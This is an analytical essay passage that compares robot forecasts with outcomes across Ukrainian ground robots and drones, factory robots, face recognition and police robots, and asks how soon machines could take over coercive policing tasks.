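Ukraine has put ground robots to work in large numbers, though before the war a forecaster could reasonably have concluded that armies had failed with them. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026) gives the army's own count of supply and evacuation missions, which rose every month from 7,511 in January 2026 to 25,143 in August. Units earn points for verified missions and can exchange the points for equipment, so part of the growth may come from better record-keeping.

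The number of vehicles is less certain. Robot Today's *FUTURE WARFARE* reports that Ukraine fielded 15,000 in 2025, more than twice as many as it had planned. If that is right, most of them must have been lost, in storage or in training by January 2026, since units recorded only one mission for every two robots that month. *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots*, published by the Ukrainian government outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that Ukraine ordered over 22,000 more in the first seven months of 2026. The $115 million, which the Pentagon committed in 2026, would have bought 38 Robotic Combat Vehicles.

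Bidochko (2026) reports in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* that about 95% of ground robot tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade are supply or evacuation, and 2% are combat. Aerial drones have made the last miles to the front deadly for people and trucks, so a slow robot that often fails is still better than sending them. One soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Six robots sent to rescue him were destroyed, and the seventh brought him back.

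A brigade that worked with the manufacturer Tencore reported losing two to five robots a day, according to an interview Tencore's chief executive gave in late 2025. Nobody publishes a national loss rate, but orders can be used to estimate a rough minimum for how long robots last. Units recorded about 86,000 supply and evacuation missions from January to July, or four for every robot ordered in those months. Missions more than doubled, so the fleet seems to have grown. That would mean fewer robots were lost than ordered, and that a robot lasts at least about four missions on average, though even a lifespan many times longer would be too short for a taxi company to survive.

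Counts of Russian losses show how uncertain such numbers are. Ukrainian officials say their forces hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, but the General Staff's count for the whole war was 3,213 on 23 November (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The larger figure may include robots that Ukrainians damaged or hit twice.

### Positions held and taken by robots

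Armed robots have had some successes. *'Not 300 but almost'* (Amir, 2026) describes a remotely controlled robot with a heavy machine gun that held a position for 45 days, in two-day stints. In 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade sent robots carrying explosives against a dugout. After the first exploded and the next approached, the surviving Russians surrendered, and aerial drones led them to Ukrainian lines, according to Defense One (2026).

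That surrender is the closest case yet to an arrest by machine. The robots could not grasp anyone, but the men believed the next one would kill them, so they gave themselves up and walked into captivity. A government could use the same threat at home only if it were willing to carry it out.

The largest attack, near Lyman in November 2026, failed. Ukrainian troops sent 28 robots and no infantry against Russian positions. According to the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal (2026), 18 robots had anti-tank launchers, two had automatic grenade launchers and eight were packed with explosives. Russian sources said Russian aerial drones stopped the robots. In *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, Axe (2026) agrees that the drones won, but he expects later attempts to get through because Ukraine is building so many robots.

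In the same area that autumn, Ukraine's Third Army Corps retook more than 176 square kilometres. Soldiers still took and held the ground, but Mykola Zinkevych, who commands a robot unit, said that robots had done up to 80% of the supply work and 90% of the evacuation of wounded soldiers, in place of about 6,000 infantrymen. He has an interest in giving a high figure, but it is plausible that robots did much of this work.

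### Who steers them

People drive nearly all of these robots remotely. Bidochko cites an estimate by the chief executive of Ark Robotics that no more than 1% of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. He also reports that each additional drone generally needs another operator. Most robots that companies call autonomous follow a set path or avoid simple obstacles, while a person makes the important decisions.

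Radio limits current ground robots much as it limited the Uran-9. Many early models were designed for a control range of two to five kilometres, but supply routes now run for 15 to 20. Crews switch between radio, satellite, fibre-optic cable and aerial relays, though Russia has been jamming the satellite frequencies since mid-2026. A broken video link can leave a robot stuck in a crater. A vehicle that works in a town may also fail in dense woodland. A robot that fetched a casualty near Pokrovsk in March took 12 hours to cover about 24 kilometres.

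Automation is starting to do some of the driving. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a robot that drove almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering, while its crew watched for mines and Russian drones. The troops had scanned the route beforehand, as Waymo does with a city. If this spreads, one person could supervise several robots on routes the army has already mapped.

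### Whether Ukraine overturns the earlier record

Ukraine has shown that armies can use ground robots at scale. Its experience is weaker evidence against the claim that robots which drive themselves and fight arrive later than forecast, since its robots mostly do neither. The army reached this scale by choosing a narrow job for the robots, buying cheap machines from more than 200 manufacturers, repairing them near the front and accepting that many would be lost. Remote driving was available to Ukraine's army, as it was to the Pentagon in 2000, when Congress set a goal that remotely driven vehicles could have met.

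Ukraine's experience suggests that a state in urgent need can overcome unsettled requirements, poor maintenance and much of the distrust of ground robots within two or three years. According to the Modern War Institute, Ukraine went from one-off experiments to thousands of vehicles in about that time. Off-road driving and resistance to radio jamming have improved more slowly, even with soldiers' lives at stake.

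Robots also save more labour per operator in supply work than they would in policing. The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 300 tons in a month, or 12,000 loads at 25 kilograms per soldier, so one person steering one robot replaces many trips on foot. A police robot that blocks a door or confronts a protester does roughly one officer's job at a time, so it saves no labour if it needs its own operator.

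## Robots that arrived on time or early

Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones* (2025) reports that Ukraine's army received nearly 15,000 ground robots in 2025 and 3 million small aerial drones, or about 200 for each ground robot. Anyone who judges robots by driverless cars, household helpers and cancelled army vehicles leaves out the kinds that came on time or early, including aerial drones, factory robots, and software that recognises faces and number plates. These examples are all successes, so they can show which kinds of robot arrive on time but not how often robots do.

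### American drone forecasts

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, has forecast drone numbers since before most businesses could legally fly one.

| FAA forecast | Number forecast | What happened | Outcome ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, for 2020 | 25,000 small drones | 488,043 commercial drones registered | 20 |
| 2012, for about 2017 | 10,000 commercial drones | About 97,000 registered | 10 |
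| January 2014, for January 2019 | 7,500 small drones | 277,386 commercial drones registered | 37 |
| 2016, for 2020 | A commercial fleet of 550,000 | 488,043 registered | 0.9 |
| 2016, for 2020 | 2.7 million commercial drones sold that year | About 94,000 newly registered | 0.03 |
| 2019, for 2023 | 835,211 commercial drones | 842,460 registered | 1.0 |

In *Seven Million UAS Predicted By 2030*, Garvey, Salerno and McMillin recall the 2011 forecast, and Schoffstall (2013) quotes the 2012 one. Michael Huerta, the FAA's head, made the 2014 forecast in *The Future of Unmanned Aviation in the U.S. Economy*, telling senators to expect 7,500 small drones within five years if rules were in place. The commercial registry opened in April 2016 and took in about 4,600 drones a month at first, according to the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. At that rate it would have passed 7,500 within two months,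 so the delay ratio for Huerta's forecast is about 0.5.

Insurance Journal (2016) reported the FAA's 2016 forecast of drone sales, which was about 29 times too high if registrations are a fair measure of sales. NBAA (2016), the business aviation association, reported the FAA's separate forecast of the drone fleet, which was based on the agency's new rules and was only slightly too high. The FAA's 2019 forecast, made once it had registration data and reported in UAS Vision's *FAA Releases Aerospace Forecast*, was within 1% of the 2023 count in Unmanned Airspace's *Contrasting fortunes for drone and AAM sectors in new FAA traffic forecast*.

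These counts include drones that no longer fly. A commercial registration lasts three years. According to the FAA, owners had registered 1,074,451 drones by the end of 2025, but only 424,516 registrations were still active. Expired registrations hardly affect the assessment of Huerta's forecast, because no registration was three years old at the end of 2018. If the FAA meant drones in use, however, they make the 2019 forecast look more accurate than it was.

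The early forecasters probably did not foresee how cheap drones would become. In 2020 about 92% of commercial drones were consumer-grade models, which cost around $2,500 on average. Businesses could buy machines that factories were already mass-producing for hobbyists.

### Drones in Ukraine

Before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, analysts mostly debated large drones such as Turkey's Bayraktar TB2, which many expected Russian air defences to shoot down quickly. Few foresaw how much both armies would rely on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers into a target using video from the drone. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* puts Ukraine's output of all military drones at 800,000 in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025.

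In December 2023 President Volodymyr Zelensky promised a million drones for 2024. *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025* (Hubina, 2025) reports that the 2025 deliveries were almost two and a half times those of 2024. This implies that the army received about 1.2 million FPV drones in 2024, so Ukraine beat the promise with FPV drones alone.

Later official targets were too high. In March 2025 the defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones that year, but the army got 3 million. That October the defence minister said Ukraine could make 20 million drones of all kinds in 2026 if its partners helped to pay (Novyny.LIVE, *Ukraine plans to build 20 million drones in 2026*). By April 2026 the plan was for just over 7 million (Wall, 2026, *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units*). Independent analysts expect 5 or 6 million (TechRadar, *Ukraine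 wants to be the biggest drone and robot producer worldwide*). The main limit seems to be money. Zelensky said Ukraine could make about 8 million unmanned systems a year but could not afford to (Janes, 2025).

In *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), Ukraine's security council attributes 60% of Russian losses to FPV drones. The council has reason to exaggerate, but Russia also seems to think the drones matter. It plans to make more than 7 million of them in 2026, according to Ukraine's General Staff in RBC-Ukraine's *Russia plans millions of FPV drones* (2026).

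### Why flying was easier

A drone flying a hundred metres up meets almost no obstacles, so it can fly straight to its destination. It does not need to detect the ditches that the American army's navigation software could not handle.

Height also helps the radio link. Over flat, bare ground, two antennas at heights h₁ and h₂ in metres can reach each other over a distance in kilometres of roughly

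distance = 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

If the operator's antenna is on a nine-metre mast, a ground robot with its antenna one metre above the ground can stay in contact out to about 16 kilometres, and a drone flying at 100 metres can do so out to about 53 kilometres. Trees, hills and buildings shorten the ground robot's range much more than the drone's.

An FPV drone costs a few hundred dollars, so an army can afford to lose most of them. Ukraine's defence minister said that drones had struck more than 800,000 verified targets in 2026, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026* (2026). If that figure is right, most of the millions of drones made never hit a verified target, and a robotaxi company could not operate with such a failure rate.

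Finally, a human pilot does the hard tasks of recognising the target, deciding whether to attack it and steering around branches and nets.

Jamming has made drones harder to pilot remotely. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies the drone uses. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so if the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer near the target is 100 metres away, the noise reaches the drone 10,000 times as strongly as the pilot's commands. The link is therefore most likely to fail in the last seconds before the drone reaches its target, when the pilot most needs it.

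Armies responded to radio jamming in two ways. Some drones now unwind a thin fibre-optic cable that carries video and commands and cannot be jammed by radio. Russian units began using these in large numbers in 2024, and Ukrainian units followed. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag. Other drones use terminal guidance, in which the pilot marks a target on the screen and software keeps the drone heading towards it after the signal fails. The software only has to follow a target that a person has already chosen, for a few seconds, through mostly empty air.

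### Factory robots

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, has published forecasts for factory robots for many years.

| IFR forecast | Number forecast | What happened | Outcome ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 191,800 robots sold worldwide in 2016 | 304,000 | 1.6 |
| 2013 | 38,000 sold in China in 2016 | 87,000 | 2.3 |
| 2017 | 950,300 working in China in 2020 | 943,000 | 1.0 |
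| 2018 | 630,000 sold worldwide in 2021 | 517,000 | 0.8 |
| 2022 | 690,000 sold worldwide in 2025 | About 600,000 | 0.9 |

The 2013 forecasts come from *World Robotics 2013* (2013), which left Chinese-made robots out of its figures for China. According to the IFR, Chinese suppliers had 31% of their home market in 2016. Excluding their robots, China bought about 60,000 that year, still 1.6 times the forecast.

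The later forecasts missed in both directions. In October 2021 the IFR's *New World Robotics 2021* (2021) forecast that yearly sales would reach 500,000 in 2024, but they passed that mark before the end of 2021. Sales have still not reached the 630,000 that *Global industrial robot sales doubled over the past five years* (2018) forecast for 2021. The IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) forecasts 655,000 in 2026, which would give the 2018 forecast a delay ratio of about 2.6.

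These were forecasts of how many factories would buy a machine that already worked, and companies had used industrial robots since the 1960s. These robots grasp and move things, which is still hard for Amazon's picking arms, but they usually stand behind a fence while a conveyor brings them the same part in the same position. Engineers designed the job this way to avoid the long tail of unusual cases. The number of robots a factory orders then depends mostly on prices, wages and the demand for cars and phones, which can rise or fall.

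China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, or 59% of the world total. The president of the International Federation of Robotics credits a national strategy that began ten years ago, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Chinese suppliers now have 55% of the home market, up from 31% in 2016. A government that wants many units of a proven machine can therefore build up an industry to make them within about a decade.

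### Recognising faces and number plates

Identifying people is the part of coercion that software can do without a robot body. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests face recognition software by having it search databases of photographs. The best software failed to find the right person in 4% of searches in 2014 and in 0.2% in 2018, when the database held portraits of about 12 million people.

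Street cameras take worse pictures, and most passers-by are not wanted. If one person in 10,000 is on the watch list and the software wrongly flags one in 1,000, it will produce ten false alerts for every true one. At a football final in Cardiff in 2017, the South Wales police received 2,470 alerts, 2,297 of them wrong. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3 million faces and received about 2,000 alerts, of which it counted ten as false. The share of wrong alerts fell from 93% to 0.5%, though the two forces used different cameras, settings and watch lists. Neither figure measures how many wanted people the software missed.

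Face recognition and number-plate cameras did not arrive early. Police in Tampa, Florida, installed face recognition in a nightlife district in 2001 and dropped it two years later, having made no arrests with it. British police developed number-plate cameras in the 1970s, and these worked much sooner, but they also spread more slowly than planned. The Independent reported in December 2005 that a national police database would store 35 million readings a day by March 2006. In 2010 The Guardian put the number at about 10 million. By 2020 every American police department serving more than a million people used such cameras.

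Police could use these systems before they were very reliable because an officer can check each alert. When an officer doesn't check properly, the person wrongly flagged suffers for it. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a false face match and held him for about 30 hours. Police can tolerate such errors much more easily than a taxi company can tolerate crashes.

### Drones sent to emergency calls

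In 2014 about 36 American law enforcement agencies flew drones. Many now send them to emergency calls. In the programs described in MITRE's *Drone as First Responder Programs* (2023), an officer sends a drone while the patrol cars are on their way, and the pilot tells the officers what the camera shows. CJTTEC, a centre that tests police technology, adds in *Drone as First Responder* that departments place the drones around a city in advance and launch them from a command centre.

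Drone programmes spread slowly after the first one began in Chula Vista, California, in 2018. The FAA approved only 50 waivers from 2018 to 2024, and each took at least 11 months, according to NationGraph's *A Police Drone Can Reach a 911 Call in 64 Seconds* (2026). After the FAA simplified the process in April 2025, it issued more than 950 in eight months (FAA's *Drone Debrief*). By February 2026 more than 1,000 police, fire and other agencies had a waiver, although not all had started flying, according to the digital rights group EFF (2026). Drones changed little in those months, so the rules must have been holding the programmes back, and a government can lift such rules whenever it likes.

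One department's drones answered more than 1,700 calls in 2024, arrived first at 72% of them and took 70 seconds on average, according to a page by Charles Werner, a retired fire chief. Las Vegas flew 75 drones on 10,000 missions in 2025. In a six-month trial in Los Angeles, drones dealt with 10% of calls without an officer attending, and another department reported 41%. Departments supplied most of these figures themselves, and none come from comparing similar calls with and without a drone. Sending drones to the calls they suit best also improves a department's numbers.

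The number of officers a force needs depends partly on whether 10% or 41% of drone flights replace an officer visit. Suppose a flight takes 20 minutes of a pilot's time and an ordinary visit takes two officers half an hour each. To save 60 minutes of officers' time, the force uses 200 minutes of pilots' time at the 10% rate and about 49 minutes at the 41% rate. At the lower rate, drones make police faster but don't reduce the number needed, unless one pilot can supervise several drones.

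China is also automating drone flight. At a police equipment fair in September 2026, Zhao (*Robotic dog plays officer*, 2026) saw drones that take off, patrol and land on their own while sending video of crowds and traffic to a command centre. A robot on show nearby could pick up a bomb, but a person controlled it remotely.

### What the successes have in common

The successes tend to share five features, but each of these also appears in a robot that failed.

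| Feature | A success that had it | A failure that also had it | Why it failed anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expendable machine | FPV drones | The 28 ground robots sent to attack near Lyman | Russian aerial drones stopped them |
| Human supervision | Police drones | Russia's Uran-9 in Syria | Operators kept losing the signal |
| Narrow task | Factory robots | LS3, which only had to carry loads | Its noise gave soldiers away, and it was hard to repair |
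| Structured or empty space | Factory robots | Amazon's Blue Jay arms | Amazon stopped using them within months |
| Tolerance of failure | Face recognition | The cars in the 2004 desert race | None got further than about 7.5 miles |

The successes in this section all combine a narrow task with simple surroundings, or need no body. None of the five failures clearly had both a narrow task and simple surroundings. Amazon's shelf-carrying robots and driverless mine trucks also fit this pattern. However, Rio Tinto's driverless trains had a narrow task on a private railway and still took twice as long as promised. The combination therefore seems to predict that a robot will work, but not that it will arrive on schedule. The pattern also comes from about a dozen cases whose outcomes were already known, and someone looking for a different pattern might have found one.

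If this pattern holds, watching, identifying and warning people are the easiest parts of coercion to automate. Striking someone from the air is the next easiest, at least while a pilot chooses the target. Searching a home or holding a struggling person is harder, because neither task is narrow or simple. A government could therefore have machines that find and kill its opponents years before it has any that can arrest them.

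## Police robots and crowds that resist

Police forces and security companies have used ground robots on patrol for more than ten years, mostly to watch, record and talk. No robot is known to have arrested anyone without human help. This is partly because robots grasp poorly and have trouble with stairs. Unlike warehouse robots, police robots also have to work around some people who want them to fail.

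### Dubai's target for 2030

In May 2017 Dubai's police stationed a robot in a police cap at the foot of the Burj Khalifa. It moved on wheels, sent live video to the operations room and had a touchscreen on which people could report crimes. According to The Times of Israel's *Robocop officer joins Dubai police* (2017), Brigadier Khaled al-Razzooqi said the police aimed for robots to make up 25% of the force by 2030. He acknowledged that robots could not replace people in making arrests.

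DW's *Dubai deploys RoboCop* (2017) described a plan to give robots a quarter of patrol duties if the machine performed as well as a human officer. This was a smaller ambition than Al-Razzooqi's, which would require one robot for every three people, or 3,000 robots for a force of 9,000 people.

In February 2026 a Dubai police captain still called one self-driving model, the DPR 02, the force's "first patrol robot", according to Reuters' *From firefighting to conducting patrols, Dubai ramps up robots use* (2026). It had started work the previous November at Global Village, a tourist attraction. According to its maker, the vehicle patrols by itself, but the command centre can also control it remotely (Robotics and Automation News, 2025).

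In September 2026 Gulf News reported that the force had deployed 36 robots, which tbreak points out are programs that do routine office tasks. About 70% of the time allowed by the 2017 target has passed. The force could still claim to have met the target by counting software, but making physical robots a quarter of its strength by 2030 looks unachievable.

### American robots on patrol

New York put a robot in the Times Square subway station in the autumn of 2023. The K5, made by the Californian company Knightscope, weighed 400 pounds and had four cameras and a help button. AFP's *New York bins subway surveillance robot* reports that it needed frequent charging, could not use stairs, and had to be accompanied by police officers, so it took up their time instead of saving it.

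The K5 robot patrolled New York's subway for two months. The New York Daily News found it in storage two months after the patrols ended, while the city's contract was still running. The city had retired it by February 2024. Some passengers had wanted to abuse it, according to Warehouse Automation's *Goodbye for Now to the Robot That Patrolled New York's Subway*, which reprints a New York Times article.

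Other American customers have given up on security robots. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* reports that the non-profit newsroom Proof News found 21 deployments since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. Dublin, Ohio, cancelled a two-year trial after less than ten months because the robot had detected no crimes and led to no tickets or arrests. San Antonio's airport tested one for a month in 2024 and found that it had trouble getting around and responded poorly to door alarms. The robot maker Knightscope has since bought a company that supplies human guards.

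These customers could hire a guard for about $40,000 a year, so they had little reason to put up with a poor robot. A government that distrusts its own police might keep one. But it would have the same problem as New York, where the robot needed an escort and so didn't reduce the number of officers required.

### Robots that kill: Dallas and San Francisco

On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers at a demonstration in Dallas, then held out inside a college building. DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016) reports that police negotiated with him by telephone for several hours. Officers then killed him with a bomb placed by a remote-controlled robot. *An Apparent First in U.S. Law Enforcement Use of Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (James, 2016), a briefing for Congress, identifies the machine as a bomb disposal robot. Associated Press' *Officials* reports that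 the explosive was a pound of C4 and that a grand jury later declined to charge the officers.

The Dallas case shows that a police force can turn an ordinary remote-controlled robot into a weapon within hours if its officers are willing. People made every decision, so the case is not evidence that robots can use force by themselves.

On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 for a policy that would have let the police use robots to deliver explosives in extreme circumstances. The San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) said that officers would control the robots, that only three senior commanders could authorise such an attack, and that the department did not plan to fit robots with guns.

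After protests, San Francisco's board reversed itself a week later, unanimously banning lethal robots for the time being and sending the question back to a committee, as the Associated Press' *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022) reported. Police in nearby Oakland had wanted robots armed with shotguns but settled for pepper spray after public opposition. In both cities the machines were ready, but public opposition kept police from using lethal ones. A dictator could mostly ignore such opposition.

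### Hangzhou's traffic squad

China has gone further with police robots on ordinary streets. On 1 May 2026 the traffic police in Hangzhou, an eastern city of more than 12 million people, put 15 robots to work near the West Lake tourist area and in shopping districts. The T2, made by SUPCON Information, is 1.88 metres tall, weighs 98 kilograms and moves on wheels. It makes traffic police gestures in time with the lights, gives directions, and warns riders who aren't wearing helmets or who stop over the line.

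If somebody ignores three reminders from China's robot traffic police, the system sends the case to a police centre, according to People's Daily's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026). Popa's *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* (2026) reports that an officer then decides what to do. The robots cannot issue fines or make arrests. Popa adds that Chinese law gives coercive powers to officers, not equipment.

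Most of the impressive figures come from the maker. *No Guns, No Arrest Powers*, an August Reuters article carried by NDTV, reports that Reuters could not verify the warnings or the fall in violations and that the Hangzhou police did not respond to questions.

| Figure | Who gives it |
|---|---|
| More than 25,000 warnings in 647.7 hours of work, by late June | People's Daily, a state newspaper |
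| More than 170,000 warnings by 20 August | SUPCON |
| Over 40% fewer monthly cases of riding without a helmet and crossing stop lines | SUPCON |
| More than 95% accuracy in recognising violations | SUPCON |
| Nearly 50 robots in about eight cities | SUPCON |
| Close to 200 robots by the end of 2026 | SUPCON's expectation |

The two totals for warnings are hard to reconcile unless the robots began working much longer each day. In the first eight weeks they worked 647.7 hours in total, or about 46 minutes a day each. People's Daily says that a robot on duty gave a warning every 103 seconds on average. To give another 145,000 warnings by 20 August at that rate, each robot would have had to work about five hours a day. That is possible, since Popa reports that the robots can run for eight or nine hours a day, but judging by the early figure, they were probably switched off for most of May and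 June.

Novelty may also explain part of the fall in violations. Without a comparison with similar intersections that had no robot, nobody can tell how much of the fall the robots caused.

SUPCON did not explain what its accuracy figure measures. If it means that up to one warning in 20 is wrong, the robots may have given as many as 8,500 wrong warnings. A wrong warning briefly irritates a cyclist, but if the robots had detained people with the same accuracy, the city would have had up to 8,500 wrongful detentions in under four months.

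The project's developers began work in June 2025 and had a squad on the street eleven months later, whereas Google and Waymo took about eleven years to offer driverless rides to the public. The traffic robot moves between preset positions and its mistakes rarely hurt anyone, so it can be much less reliable than a robotaxi.

### Other patrols in China and Singapore

Shenzhen Daily's *Humanoid robot now running traffic duty in Longgang* (2026) describes a robot that directs vehicles at a busy Shenzhen junction with no traffic police present. The authorities also plan to use robots to help with drunk-driving checks and collect evidence. *China's Robocops Are Scaling Up After 170,000 Traffic Warnings* (Jungco, 2026) reports similar machines in Kashgar and Ordos.

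On 1 November 2026, a two-legged robot from DEEP Robotics joined the patrols at the Hangzhou Marathon, which had 36,000 runners. *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports the company's claim that the robot can patrol preset routes, detect people crossing the road and broadcast warnings. Marathon crowds are dense but friendly, and police officers were present.

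Singapore plans to have humanoid robots working alongside its Home Team, which includes the police and the fire service, by 2028. Sun (2026), in *AI humanoid robots to be deployed with Home Team officers by 2028*, says they will take on dangerous and routine tasks.

All these deployments are tiny compared with the human force. China has about two million uniformed police, according to The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024). If SUPCON reached 200 robots, there would be one robot for every 10,000 officers.

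### Weber's forecast and Pei's informers

In *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, Valentin Weber (2025) of the German Council on Foreign Relations predicted that robots would move beyond supporting human officers and "start directly arresting dissidents". He gave no date, so the forecast has no delay ratio yet, but he wrote that humanoid robots would "soon" rival or surpass people's physical abilities.

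Weber calls today's Chinese surveillance "disembodied". Cameras, phones and software can find a person, and the authorities can block her train ticket or stop her car from starting, but somebody still has to go to her door. He thinks the Communist Party wants machines to do this. As evidence, he describes a network in one Hangzhou district that includes drones, driverless cars and a humanoid robot called Bin Xiaoxin. The machines can recognise faces and make three-dimensional records of crime scenes. The network is good evidence of what the police want, but weak evidence that robots will soon detain anyone, because neither ability involves holding a person.

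His most plausible route to an automated arrest doesn't require robotic hands. A dissident gets into her self-driving car, the doors lock by remote command, and the car drives her to a police station. Carmakers already have most of the necessary technology. But this method works only on people who get into self-driving cars, and dissidents would presumably stop using them once they heard about the first few arrests.

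Minxin Pei, a political scientist who studies the Chinese security services, argued in a 2024 essay that millions of informers and spies had done more than cameras or AI to let Beijing suppress dissent. In an interview with Cheung (2024), *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*, he discussed his estimate that China has up to 15 million informants, or more than seven for every uniformed police officer. They include taxi drivers, shop owners and people's colleagues. Only about 3% of the information from the largest category of informants concerns people the state regards as enemies, such as dissidents. Officials use the rest to learn what is going on in society.

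Pei thinks people can defeat surveillance technology fairly easily, by wearing a hat and mask against cameras and wrapping their phones in aluminium foil, but cannot easily avoid an informer whose identity they don't know. The technology was harder to defeat in his own account of the November 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns, where protesters hid their faces but the police traced them through their phones and arrested many of them.

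Weber accepts Pei's description of the present system, but they disagree more about its future. Pei told Cheung that high technology costs money instead of saving it, because the equipment needs constant upgrades and cameras stop working when they get dirty. Local governments pay 85% of the domestic security budget and are short of money. Robots would need even more maintenance than cameras because they have motors and batteries.

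The party also has a political reason for using so many people. Pei argues that it keeps several rival agencies so that no single one controls what the leaders know. Weber replies that cameras and AI now give the leaders a separate stream of information that lower-level officials have not had a chance to distort. If he is right, automation could reduce the leaders' dependence on the secret police long before robots make arrests.

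A robot sent to someone's home would replace the police officer, but not the informer who supplied the address. Software that reads messages might do part of the informer's work, but it cannot socialize with people in person. AI will probably replace many of the informers who report on the general mood before it replaces those who befriend dissidents.

### What robots do unaided today

Here "unaided" means that nobody steers the machine or makes its decisions while it works.

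| Task | Does a robot do it unaided? | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | Yes | Dubai's patrol vehicle, automatic drones |
| Identify | Yes, though an officer usually checks the match | Face recognition |
| Warn | Yes | Traffic robots in Hangzhou and Shenzhen |
| Block | No, apart from fixed gates and locked doors | People can walk around a traffic robot |
| Disperse | No | Robots give directions to cooperative crowds |
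| Search | No | Officers steer bomb disposal robots into buildings |
| Detain | No | Some Chinese robots can fire a net, but officers must take the person away |
| Use force | Not in any known police case | Dallas, by remote control |

Robots do the three tasks that involve no physical contact. The Chinese government is interested in using robots for these tasks in political policing as well as traffic. Wang reports in *China's security state sells an AI dream* that a researcher for the security ministry told a 2025 conference that robots could reduce the need for street patrols if developers trained them to look for things like protest banners.

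Alison Sile Chen-Zhao, who studies AI and surveillance at the University of California San Diego, told Wang that surveillance can deter people without being very accurate, because people take fewer risks when they think someone is watching. This probably holds as long as they also expect officers to come. In Tempe, Arizona, a security robot ordered a man named Adam Pioth to "leave the premises". He outwitted it, and the video went viral. He told Proof News that he visited the robots often, and that later they stopped, looked at him and moved on slowly.

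### Why opponents are harder than accidents

A robotaxi encounters odd situations by chance. The chance that something goes wrong on a given occasion is therefore an average over all the kinds of situation it might meet:

average failure rate = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + p₃f₃ + …

Here p is how often each kind of situation comes up, and f is the probability that the robot fails in that situation. A rare situation adds little to the average, even if the robot always fails in it, because its p is small.

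Once opponents know which kind of situation a police robot handles worst, they can create that situation every time, and the robot's overall failure rate becomes its failure rate in that situation. Suppose a police force can choose between two robots, and there are 1,000 equally common kinds of situation.

| | Failure rate when situations arise by chance | Failure rate against opponents who know the weak point |
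|---|---|---|
| Robot A handles 999 kinds perfectly and always fails at one | 1 in 1,000 | Every time |
| Robot B fails 2% of the time at every kind | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 |

A taxi company should choose Robot A, which fails one-twentieth as often, but a police force that expects organised resistance should choose Robot B. Road tests would not show Robot B's advantage, because the 3/p rule estimates only how often a machine fails in situations that come up by chance.

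Opponents first have to find a weak point. If 50 people each try one new trick a day against Robot A, they will find one that works in about ten days on average. They can then publish a video of the trick, which will work on every robot that runs the same software. Human officers have weak points too, but these differ from one officer to the next.

Engineers can repair a weakness once they know about it, so the contest depends on how fast they work. Suppose a robot has ten such weaknesses and engineers repair them one at a time. Then

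days on which some trick works = number of weaknesses × days per repair

The 50 people would find the first weakness after about two days and all ten after about 18. If each repair takes two weeks, they will have at least one working trick for about 140 days. If each takes one day, they will have one for only ten days. This assumes that every repair holds and creates no new weakness. Waymo's first repair for freeway construction zones did not hold, even though nobody was trying to defeat it.

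### Cones, fires and delivery robots

In July 2023 activists in San Francisco found that they could stop a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. The group, Safe Street Rebel, opposed the expansion of robotaxi services and posted videos showing others how to do it. With no driver to remove the cone, both Cruise's and Waymo's cars generally stayed where they were until somebody else did.

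The usual safety estimates did not include cones placed on bonnets, because this almost never happens by accident. The trick worked because the cars stopped as a precaution. A police robot that kept moving when something covered its sensors would be harder to stop this way, but it could run into people, including officers. The protest did not achieve its political aim, since California allowed both companies to expand their paid services in August.

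Crowds have also attacked driverless cars. In February 2024, people celebrating the Lunar New Year in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed and burned an empty Waymo car. On 8 June 2025, during protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, people set fire to at least five Waymo cars downtown. Waymo temporarily stopped serving the area and said it did not think protesters had singled out its vehicles.

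Five cars are a small loss to a company that now has 4,000. Waymo's decision to withdraw its cars from the area where the crowd was matters more for policing. That was the right choice for a taxi company, but a police force that did the same would have given up control of the street.

Delivery robots face milder hostility. Passers-by have kicked them, tipped them over and tried to steal them or the food inside. After two people tried to steal a Serve Robotics delivery robot in Los Angeles, the company gave its video to the police, who made arrests. Video probably discourages many attackers, but only because human police can act on it. Robots that replaced those police would lose this protection.

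Attacks on driverless cars and delivery robots are imperfect evidence of how crowds would treat police robots. The machines were unarmed, their owners did not want to hurt anyone, and most attackers risked little. People would be more careful around a machine that could injure them or call armed officers. But the attackers were mostly activists, vandals and people out late, and an organised opposition with a serious grievance would try harder.

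### Replacing, improving and sending more machines

A government can replace a broken robot, as Ukraine's army does near the front, and nobody mourns it. A ruler whose police lose a confrontation also has to worry that some will join the crowd, which damaged robots don't do.

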